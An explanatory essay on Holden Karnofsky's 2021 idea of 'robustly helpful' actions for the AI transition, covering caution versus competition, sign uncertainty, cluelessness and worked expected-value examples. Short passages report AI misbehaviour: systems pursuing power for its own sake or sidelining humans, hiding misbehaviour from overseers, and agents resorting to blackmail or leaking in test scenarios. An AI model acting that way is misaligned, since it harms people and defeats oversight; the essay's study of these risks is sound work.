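# Robustly helpful actions: Holden Karnofsky's heuristic for the most important century

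## What did Karnofsky advise in 2021, and why?

"Robustly helpful" actions are those that seem likely to improve the outcome of advanced artificial intelligence whichever of the plausible views about AI proves right. Holden Karnofsky, an American nonprofit executive, used the phrase to introduce a short list of advice in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes, on September 14, 2021. He thought that most of what a person could do about AI might make things better or worse, and that it was often hard to tell which, so he tried to list the exceptions.

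Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he recounts co-founding GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health, and later Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that takes more risks. When Open Philanthropy divided its leadership in June 2021, Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep the grants aimed at the very long-run future, including those on risks from advanced AI, and Alexander Berger would run the work on global health and wellbeing. Karnofsky therefore had a practical reason to work out what helps, since he was already funding work in this area.

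### The claim behind the advice

The post belongs to a series in which Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. *The Most Important Century*, his short introduction to the series, argues that humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events this century, and that whatever replaces them may build a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

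Transformative AI would cause all this. The term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a higher bar than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser noted that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

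In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focused on one kind of transformative AI, which he called PASTA and defined as AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. New ideas currently depend on human minds, whose number grows slowly. AI systems that could do the same work could also copy themselves and design better successors, so more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

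The same post explains why such systems could be dangerous. Developers build modern AI largely by trial and error, strengthening whatever connections produce the result they want. This produces a vast set of numbers that they can barely interpret. Suppose a system gets a positive signal whenever its work happens to bring more electric power under its control. It might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice until the system was very capable. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that do not pursue goals at odds with what people want.

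In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100 in *Forecasting transformative AI*. If it did arrive this century, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events and, if that happened, at least a 50% chance that their successors could create the galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying two thirds by these two minimums gives about 17%, which fits the 15–30% chance he gave to this being the most important century "in one sense or another". He admitted that there was no field of experts to confirm or contradict him. An Open Philanthropy report that deliberately ignored the details of AI research, and looked mainly at how long and how hard people had been trying, gave lower figures of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

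### Caution and competition

Stakes that high are an obvious reason to act, but Karnofsky's difficulty was that two reasonable views of the situation lead to opposite recommendations.

In what he called the caution frame, the main danger is building powerful AI too fast or carelessly. Behind it lies a ranking of four ways the transition could go, from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI. AI systems with objectives of their own spread through space in pursuit of them, and sideline humans or drive them extinct.
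2. Adversarial technological maturity. The AI systems are not misaligned, but countries or coalitions with extremely advanced technology rush to expand before their rivals do. This could end in war, or in one regime entrenching itself permanently across much of the galaxy.
3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and strike a bargain. Each might have the right to create a certain number of digital people (conscious people who exist as software) within a limited region of space.
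4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to delay every irreversible step, and people take their time deciding together what they want from the future. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the Long Reflection.

Karnofsky did not treat this order of outcomes as absolute. A scramble that handed power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI. But if the order is roughly right, the world does better by avoiding a race. People who hold this view might work on trust between the major powers, for instance by creating an AI version of Pugwash, the conference on reducing the risk of military conflict, or by resisting hawkish foreign policy. They might also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and press AI labs to think harder before they publish results or scale them up. Delay would allow more time for alignment research,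 diplomacy, and gaining strategic clarity, which means knowing enough about how AI will develop to tell which aims are worth pursuing.

In the competition frame, what matters most is which countries, companies or people get powerful AI first. The government of the first country to get it could decide whether and how to regulate an explosion of new technologies, and the leading companies would have unusual influence over those decisions. Someone who holds this view and thinks they can already tell who should lead might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up labs whose leaders seem wise.

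Extra public money for AI research in a democracy looks helpful on the competition view, because it raises the odds that a tolerable government makes the crucial choices, but harmful on the caution view, because it intensifies the race and leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. In foreign policy, the competition view often favours an adversarial stance and the caution view a cooperative one. Karnofsky conceded that the division was a simplification, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to build a big enough lead that it could slow down later. So even a settled preference for caution does not tell you whether to speed up or slow down.

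He expected the competition frame to attract more support than it deserved. People find it more stirring to help the good guys win than to help everyone avoid a bad outcome with impersonal causes, and they tend to be too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured lab is also exciting and can be lucrative. People fear falling behind a rival more readily than they fear misaligned AI, which strikes many as science fiction. These biases are reasons to distrust the frame's appeal, but they don't show that it is wrong. The ranking above is a more direct reason for caution, since Karnofsky feared that too much competitive thinking would lead people to play down misalignment and rush out unsafe systems. Even so, he put "serious weight on both frames" and was unsure which was more useful, if either was.

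(He was not a detached observer of the industry. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of the AI company Anthropic. He joined the company himself in 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that the marriage gives him a big financial stake in its success.)

### Why he could not settle it

Much depends on how hard the alignment problem is. Some people think it is very hard and that the only hope is to have a lot of time and no race, so they strongly favor caution. Others expect it to be easy, or think the worry is confused, and for them the remaining question is who will have the technology.

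To show that nobody knew, Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. It asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The answers ran from under 5% to over 95%, but the medians were 20% and 30%, so the extremes were not typical. Only 44 people replied, and many of them added that their numbers were unstable. The survey is very weak as an estimate of the risk, but it seems good enough for Karnofsky's purpose, which was to show that people who thought about the problem for a living had not converged. He also mentioned a private survey about the chance of "doom" before 2070 from this kind of problem, with answers from under 1% to over 50%,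 and said there were very thoughtful people at both ends.

Knowing how hard alignment is would still leave other questions open. In 2021 Karnofsky did not know whether transformative AI was 10 to 20 years away or much further, or whether AI systems would go from limited to very capable suddenly or gradually. He also did not know whether to hope for government or private projects, or what a government should do once it gained the power to accelerate science dramatically. He therefore found it very hard to say whether a given action raised the odds of a good long-run outcome. His examples included starting a new AI lab and advocating more caution and safeguards in AI development, although he was more inclined to defend the latter.

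### The four kinds of action

Karnofsky still thought a few things were clearly valuable. The first was technical research on the alignment problem. The Cold Takes post gives examples from the time: training AI systems on human feedback so that their summaries reflect hard-to-define preferences, working out how AI systems reason, stopping them from making terrible judgments about images designed to fool them, and theoretical work on how a very advanced system might still be predictable in the ways that matter. Karnofsky argued that such research could reduce the risk of misaligned AI and also show how big the risk is. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, finding that out would help people choose between caution and competition.

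Karnofsky next recommended research for strategic clarity, meaning work on the other open questions. The reasoning is that if people cannot tell which actions help because they lack answers to these questions, it makes sense to look for the answers in the meantime.

He also recommended helping governments and societies become, in his words, "well, nicer". Helping some Country X get ahead in AI could be good or bad, but working towards a Country X with more inclusive values, and with decision-makers who are more likely to be thoughtful, seemed to him good either way. Of the four arguments, this one shows most plainly what he meant by robust, because he replaces an action that might do harm with a related one that he thinks is clearly good. He did not explain how to bring about these changes in a country.

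The last item was spreading ideas and building communities. Karnofsky thought the world was extremely short of people who believed that AI could bring rapid and radical change, took the alignment problem and the caution frame seriously, and wanted the best long-run outcome for the whole world rather than money or an advantage for their own country. He especially wanted such people inside AI labs and governments. Most of the benefit would come later, when someone had worked out which actions help and these people were in a good position to take them. Whether the four items help in every scenario is open to dispute, and in 2025 Karnofsky himself told 80,000 Hours that even alignment research could backfire.

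Karnofsky lists donating to organisations in the field after these, with a question mark. Although his job was to give money away, he saw "no easy translation" between money and better odds, and he doubted that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would let anyone stop worrying about the alignment problem. He thought that too few people were paying attention and too little was understood, and that simply spending more money would not fix this.

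Karnofsky did not define "robustly helpful" or state a general rule in the post. He came closest to a definition when he remarked that these actions "seem likely to improve humanity's prospects regardless". A fair reading is that one should prefer actions that help across scenarios to actions whose overall effect might be good or bad, but this is a reconstruction. He did not say how sure one has to be that an action is safe, or how to choose between a modest, reliable benefit and a large, doubtful one. The case for avoiding actions that might be bad overall also needs more argument than he gave there.

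### "Call to Vigilance"

Karnofsky's four kinds of action offered little to many readers, who could not do alignment research or reform a government. He addressed these readers in *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of the series, where he explained that he could not honestly end with the usual call to action. He asked them not to rush to "do something" and then move on, but to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to take important actions when the time came.

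His suggestions were fairly ordinary. Readers could learn about AI, science and technology generally, and the relevant parts of policy and national security. They could move their careers in a relevant direction when a chance appeared, and meet others with the same concerns. He thought the effective altruism community was the best place to do that at the time. He also asked readers to fill in a form describing their skills and interests, because he and his colleagues were often looking for a particular kind of person and did not know who fit the description.

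In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the question of what to do had been the "lamest part" of the series. He said he had chosen the title because he had no actions to give people. He was a little harsh about the earlier list, though two of its four items, research for strategic clarity and community building, were mostly ways to prepare for decisions that nobody yet knew how to make.

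## Why avoid actions that might help or might harm?

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect would be good or bad. It differs from being unsure how much good an action will do, a problem with any project that may fail. Muehlhauser described sign uncertainty in 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by shifting AI development to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or might leave too little time to prepare. Muehlhauser was unsure whether he would want these things to happen, even if a funder could bring them about.

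In a footnote, Karnofsky calculated how a risk of harm reduces the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the chance of benefit stays at 40% but there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

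The risky grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and is worth making if nothing better is available. But a funder that requires a certain amount of good per dollar may have to reject it. If the chance of harm rises to 30%, a unit costs $100,000, and at 40% the grant is worth nothing on average. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for a few large successes. Muehlhauser argued that this approach can tolerate more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do damage.

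He added that he was not suggesting "anything different from normal cost-benefit analysis". Under that analysis, a chance of harm counts against an action in proportion to how likely and how bad the harm is, but doesn't by itself rule the action out. Anyone who wants to avoid, as a rule, actions that might help or might harm needs a further argument.

### Three meanings of "robust"

The alternative to a doubtful action is supposed to be a robust one, but people use the word in at least three ways:

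- **Good in every scenario considered.** The action helps if the caution frame is right, and it also helps if the competition frame is right.
- **Good in expectation under every reasonable set of probabilities.** People who disagree about how likely each scenario is can still agree that the action does more good than harm on average.
- **Backed by a stable estimate.** More evidence or more thought would probably not change one's opinion of the action.

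An action that helps in every scenario has a positive expected value whatever probabilities one assigns to the scenarios. But an action that does harm in one scenario can also have a positive expected value across a wide range of probabilities. For example, an action might be worth +100 if the competition frame is right and −10 if the caution frame is right. Its expected value is positive if the chance that the caution frame is right is below about 91%, so people who put that chance anywhere from 20% to 80% could all support it. A stable estimate also doesn't imply that an action helps, since one can be very sure that a project is useless.

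Karnofsky's remark that his actions seemed likely to help "regardless" is closest to "good in every scenario", but even someone who knew which frame was right could not be certain of an action's effects. The fairest reading is that a robustly helpful action does more good than harm on average under each plausible view. Its expected value is then positive under any mixture of those views. In Cold Takes, he introduced the list as things that "seem clearly valuable", which suggests that his opinion of them was also fairly stable.

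Choosing robust actions also differs from guarding against the worst case, which means comparing actions only by how they turn out in the worst scenario. Someone guarding against the worst case might support a very long worldwide halt to AI development because it blocks misaligned AI, even if the halt does a lot of harm in every scenario where alignment is easy. A small research grant can be robust in all three senses and still leave the worst outcome about as likely as before.

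### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that the caution frame is right, and suppose someone has to choose between speeding up a favoured AI lab and funding alignment research.

| Action | Caution frame right | Caution frame wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the lab | −80 | +100 | 100 − 180p |
| Fund alignment research | +15 | +15 | 15 |

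Speeding up the lab has the higher expected value when 100 − 180p is greater than 15, or when p is below about 0.47. Someone who puts p at 0.3 expects 46 units from speeding up the lab, so they give up 31 expected units if they choose the research because it is safe. A preference for robust actions can therefore lose a lot of expected value, and the loss is largest for people who are fairly confident that the caution frame is wrong.

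Suppose the person can find out which frame is right before choosing. They would then fund research if the caution frame is right and speed up the lab if it is wrong. At p = 0.5, the expected value is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 100 = 57.5. The best they could do without knowing was 15, so finding out is worth 42.5, nearly three times as much as the research.

That figure is an upper limit, because a study may identify the wrong frame. At p = 0.5, a study that identifies the right frame 80% of the time is worth 24.5, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 6.5. Below about 53%, a study is worth nothing because no result would change the decision. The calculation also assumes that it will still be possible to speed up the lab when the answer arrives. A study is worth less to people who are already nearly sure. At p = 0.9, even a perfect answer adds only 8.5.

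This explains why Karnofsky put research for strategic clarity on his list, though it does not itself make any AI system safer. People gain the most from learning more when they are unsure which of two actions to take and either could be a serious mistake.

### Where the idea came from

Ordinary expected value does not explain how wary Karnofsky was of doubtful actions in 2021. His older essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) comes closer to explaining it. In that essay, sequence thinking means building a single model of a decision, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any perspective that may be missing something important, however large the numbers it produces.

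Karnofsky's example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker discounts the space charity's estimated benefit for speculative calculations, doubts about the organisation, expert opinion and a poor track record. Together, these discounts reduce the estimate by a factor of 8,000, but the space charity still wins because the imagined benefit is so large. The cluster thinker counts the huge estimate as one point in the space charity's favour and chooses the vaccines because more well-supported points favour them.

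In this essay, Karnofsky defined robustness as the "odds that my view would remain stable on this point" given more information, more perspectives or more intelligence, though he admitted that the definition was not very precise. He expected most of the effect of a donation to come from factors that nobody had thought of, and he thought expert opinion and common-sense morality were better guides to such factors than a list of foreseen outcomes. He also thought that sequence thinkers were too quick to act on their best guess when they could look for reasons to revise it.

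In the invented example, the +100 for speeding up the lab depends on guesses that its leaders are wise, will stay ahead and will use the lead well. The −80 is no more certain. If a cluster thinker caps the size of each figure at 20, the expected value of speeding up the lab becomes 20 − 40p. That beats the research only when p is below 0.125, so almost everyone should then choose the research.

This is probably the best argument for treating sign uncertainty as more than a discount on an action's expected value, but it is weaker when applied to AI. Cluster thinking works well when there are track records and settled expert opinion to use, and transformative AI has little of either. The claim that this is the most important century is also a long chain of guesses, of the kind Karnofsky warns about in the essay. He did allow that careful work can make a long argument robust, and he listed the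 views of people who worry about global catastrophes and the long-term future among the ideas he had first resisted and later thought extremely important. He also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas, and that cluster thinking was better for the final choice between given options.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, ends with advice that looks much more like Karnofsky's list. Bostrom recommended working on problems whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios, using methods that people with very different moral views could accept. His main candidates, strategic analysis and building the capacity to act later, correspond closely to Karnofsky's research for strategic clarity and his community building.

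### Is any action robust?

The heuristic assumes that people can list the scenarios that matter and roughly predict how an action would turn out in each. The most serious objection is that they cannot. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless version of this worry from a troubling one.

The harmless version starts from the fact that small acts have huge consequences. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay her and everyone you both meet by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay is enough to change which child. You have then partly caused that child's whole life and everything that follows from it. These effects don't cancel out in the end. Greaves compared them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The typical distance from the start still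 grows with the square root of the number of steps.

So nobody can know that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves argued that we should give such matching stories equal probability, so that they cancel out when we compare expected values and only the foreseeable effects count. Philosophers disagree about when this reasoning is sound, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

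Greaves called the troubling version complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example was giving away bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so one cannot assume they cancel out. Muehlhauser's question about tighter AI regulation has the same structure.

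One way to describe this state of mind is as a set of reasonable probabilities with no grounds for picking one. In the invented example, suppose any p from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable. The expected value of speeding up the lab then runs from +46 to −26, while the research is worth 15 throughout. The research is robust in that it beats doing nothing on every reasonable probability, but it does not beat speeding up the lab on all of them. On a permissive rule that Greaves considered, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better on all the reasonable probabilities, so both actions are acceptable. On a strict rule, an action is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any of them, so neither action is acceptable. She preferred a third account, on which there may be no fact of the matter about whether either action is acceptable.

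Anthony DiGiovanni went further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), part of a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the deeper problem is unawareness. People have never thought of many of the outcomes that could decide whether an action is good, and they can picture others only vaguely. He proposed calculating an action's expected value under every plausible way of filling in these gaps, which gives a range rather than a single number. If neither of two actions has the higher expected value in every case, nobody can say which is better for the world as a whole.

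The invented example is easy to upset in this way. Suppose there is a third scenario, with probability r, that nobody has thought of and in which alignment research does 60 units of harm. The research is then worth 15 − 75r, which is negative once r is above 0.2. It is hard to see how anyone could show that r is below 0.2 for a scenario they haven't imagined. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argued that we can't assume unknown harms and benefits cancel out, as they do in the case of the old lady, because discovering one new consideration should also change what a person expects of those still undiscovered, and there is no reason for the two sides to stay exactly balanced. He concluded that concern for everyone, everywhere, at all times gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, would still apply.

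One reply to DiGiovanni is that his argument proves too much. Greaves had already noted that choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve weighty reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people decide without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni answered that people understand everyday choices much better, and that the problem starts when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. It is hard to say where that point lies, and the lack of a clear line is the main complaint in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition about his argument.

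Another reply is that people's hunches about what will help are at least slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to act on. DiGiovanni objected that there is no direct evidence of this for effects on such a large scale, and that hunches may reflect which ideas people find interesting. He is right that the evidence is thin, but his opponents need only a small correlation between hunches and what helps. The two sides disagree about whether thin evidence should leave someone with a weak preference or none.

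The competition settled little. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays and reported that the judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, did not award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000. The winner, Elliott Thornley, did not dispute that people might have only a range of probabilities, but argued that they can still rule out an option if a lottery between other options beats it on every probability in the range. With the invented numbers, an action worth +20 if caution is wrong and +5 if it is right does worse than a lottery with an 8% chance of speeding up the lab and a 92% chance of funding the research, which is worth 21.8 if caution is wrong and 7.4 if it is right. This allows some comparisons but leaves open which of the remaining actions to choose.

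### Does it help to prepare and learn?

Karnofsky's advice to find out more and get ready seems to anticipate the objection. It works very well against ordinary sign uncertainty. In the earlier example, a person thinks any p from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable and so cannot rank the lab against the research. For every p in that range, finding out which frame is right before choosing beats both actions by at least 25.5 units.

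That result depends on learning affecting only the learner's decision. Reading privately comes close to this, but published findings about how AI will develop are also useful to people who want to build it faster. Building a community gives influence to people who may later use it badly, and money saved for a better opportunity can't be spent on one that is about to close. Each of these side effects could be good or bad in the long run, so unawareness applies to them as well. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions, including those that involve learning.

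In its strongest form, the objection applies to preparing and learning, as it does to every other action. Someone who accepts the whole argument can no longer claim that robust actions are better for the long-run future, but they also have no more reason to take a risky action, such as speeding up an AI lab, than to study the question.

DiGiovanni warned readers who reject his conclusion not to carry on as before, because what they should do depends on where they think his argument fails. Those who would set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably work on near-term problems, such as malaria. Those who trust their best guesses about the whole future should take into account as many strange considerations as they can. Those who think a few cautious steps avoid the problem should take those steps, for example by saving resources until the situation is clearer. This last suggestion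 is close to what Karnofsky told his readers to do in 2021.

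## Do the four kinds of action he listed help in every scenario?

The cluelessness objection counts against every action equally, so it is no reason to doubt the actions on Karnofsky's list in particular. Someone who sets the objection aside still has to check whether those actions do more good than harm in both the caution frame and the competition frame.

### Alignment research

In 2021, Karnofsky's first example of alignment research was training AI systems on human feedback. Researchers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the method became a normal part of how companies make chatbots.

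Some people who worry about AI risk think this did harm, because a model that does what people ask is more useful, so it earns more money, attracts more investment and brings dangerous systems closer. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT alone did as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He doubted that others would have done the work as soon. He said that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

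Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users and made it much easier to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. When Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept the figure. He also estimated, further down the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. These numbers are all guesses, but the two men disagreed less than it first appeared.

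Christiano thought RLHF was useful because researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on RLHF. One commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the benefits would have arrived anyway too. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, which is true, but it also applies to the harms. Earlier experience with RLHF was probably worth a few days or weeks of lost time if the general approach can work. Christiano accepted that if it can't, most of the benefits aren't real.

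Another possible harm is unrelated to speed. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky worried that better training would make alarming incidents rarer and convince people that AI was safe, when the systems had only learned to misbehave where nobody would notice. Christiano answered a similar charge by saying that RLHF makes it easier to produce and study realistic examples of such problems. Both could be true, and which matters more depends on whether companies look for hidden problems after the visible ones are gone.

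Christiano did not defend all work called alignment research. He wrote that work on RLHF isn't automatically good on balance and that each project needs an argument that it fixes an important failure, a condition that Karnofsky's list doesn't include.

### Does safety research just make AI more capable?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a way to tell safety progress from general progress. They gave 26 chat models a score for general capability, based on the main pattern in their results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

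| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
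| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better results on any of the first four benchmarks and call it safety progress, which the paper calls "safetywashing". By contrast, more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so nobody can expect ordinary progress to fix it.

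The study compares finished models, so it does not show that alignment research makes AI more capable. A high correlation may only mean that better models get more questions right. Measuring the spillover from RLHF would require comparing similar models trained with and without it, and then estimating how much investment the difference attracted. The study is better evidence for the narrower worry that some work presented as safety research targets things companies would improve anyway.

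Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same thing, although the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one popular bias test, for example, a model must say which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate. The researchers warned that weak agreement between safety tests may mean that "safety" covers many different things, rather than that the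 tests are bad.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks. Three safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. In a separate test of 21 models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). The sample is small, but the result suggests that some safety problems get worse as models improve. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general progress would predict.

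Alignment research is therefore most likely to help in both frames when it addresses problems that persist or get worse as AI becomes more capable. Even someone who mainly cares who gets powerful AI first has a reason to want this research, since getting it first is little use if you can't control it.

### Research for strategic clarity

*Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) lists eleven questions that Karnofsky wanted strategic research to answer. Four are about alignment: how hard it is, which experiments would show this, which well-defined research projects would help, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Another four are about how to compare different long-run futures, how much it matters which country or company gets transformative AI first, what a realistic good transition would look like, and what a lab or government should do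 as transformative AI gets close. The other three are which uses of AI would change the world first, how suddenly this would happen, and how funders should invest their money in the meantime.

Good answers would let funders spend far more. If alignment proved very hard, Karnofsky thought they could spend huge sums on persuading people and helping governments and labs coordinate. If it proved easier, they could speed up AI development in places likely to use it wisely. He wanted either option to look like "at least a somewhat robustly good bet" before funders spent billions on it. He explains in a footnote that such a bet can have a downside, but must look good after the best analysis and discussion people can reasonably manage. This is close to the "stable estimate" meaning of robust, and it allows actions that would do harm if the caution frame were right, as long as careful research had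 made that seem unlikely.

So strategic research could eventually lead someone to speed up a lab, and whether that helps depends on the research being right. In the earlier invented example, someone who completely trusts a study no better than a coin toss loses 2.5 units on average, because they sometimes speed up the lab when they shouldn't.

Karnofsky thought the questions were extremely hard because they are vague and open-ended, and many people would not know where to start. He estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work on such questions full-time. As a test, he suggested that readers try to picture a day's work on one question, then read the background, then spend a day on it and see whether they managed two focused hours. People who got that far could try four weeks, but he expected most to give up before then. In the comments, Caleb Parikh of the Centre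 for Effective Altruism wrote that he had met many people who supported others trying such work, but few who had put much effort into it themselves.

Some of Karnofsky's questions now have better answers. The clearest case is his question about which well-defined alignment projects would help. By July 2025, he could list 39 projects on AI risk for 80,000 Hours. One of the technical projects is to train deliberately deceptive models and test which methods detect them, which also helps answer his question about informative experiments. On his question about early applications, he had come to think that the main worry was the use of AI to do AI research.

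Karnofsky's question about suddenness also has a partial answer. He wanted to know whether the importance and dangers of AI would become common knowledge while there was still time to act. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention in September 2026, with the heads of leading AI companies calling for a slowdown. The dangers are no longer obscure, but this doesn't tell us how much time is left.

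The most important questions for choosing between caution and competition are still open. In 2025, Karnofsky gave a roughly 50% chance that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless, so he hadn't settled how hard alignment is. People also disagree about which company they should want to build advanced AI first, as the dispute over Anthropic shows.

### "Nicer" governments

Almost everyone would like governments to be more thoughtful and have better values, but Karnofsky's wording gives little practical guidance. People in the two frames would also disagree about which governments had improved. Someone focused on competition might think a thoughtful government would see the danger of an authoritarian rival and invest heavily in AI, while someone focused on caution might say a thoughtful government would avoid responding that way.

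They do agree that no ruler or faction should use AI to entrench its power permanently, and that officials should understand the technology. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's dominance, and admitted that he didn't feel great about any of them. Work on limits to executive power, or on checks on how officials use AI, would therefore be a more specific version of his third item.

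*Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, suggests building governments' capacity to regulate AI before anyone knows exactly what rules they will need. This capacity takes a long time to build, so governments that wait for certainty may not be ready in time. The essay argues that starting early makes sense for both optimists and pessimists.

This is much easier to act on than "nicer", but a government that understands AI well enough to regulate it is also better equipped to race. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that government culture seemed especially obsessed with staying ahead of other countries, and less interested in dangers that threaten everyone. If he is right, more expertise could make the race worse unless officials' priorities change too. But leaving governments alone isn't safe either, since he told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he saw no way to get AI risk down to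 a low level without government policy playing an important part. Better government is a good aim in both frames, but people need to judge each proposal separately.

### Spreading ideas

Karnofsky himself gave the best argument against his fourth item. In his 2023 post on spreading messages, he imagined trying to convince a friend that AI could become very powerful soon and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing in the power, so you start there. Unfortunately, the power is also easier to understand than the danger. The friend accepts that part, decides that the right people should build AI first, and sets out to help them do it as fast as possible.

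Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", though he felt he shouldn't give examples, which makes the claim hard to check. He had spent years talking to funders and AI researchers, so he was well placed to notice such cases, but he also had good reason to want his own writing to have helped.

He still disagreed with people who thought that raising awareness had done more harm than good by attracting investment. In a footnote, he imagined a world where nobody had tried to raise awareness, and thought it would be worse overall. It might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but it would have almost no awareness of the biggest risks and no community working on them. A few extra years would help little if nobody used them to prepare, but some people might have noticed the risks later without any campaign, and we can't observe the world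 he imagined.

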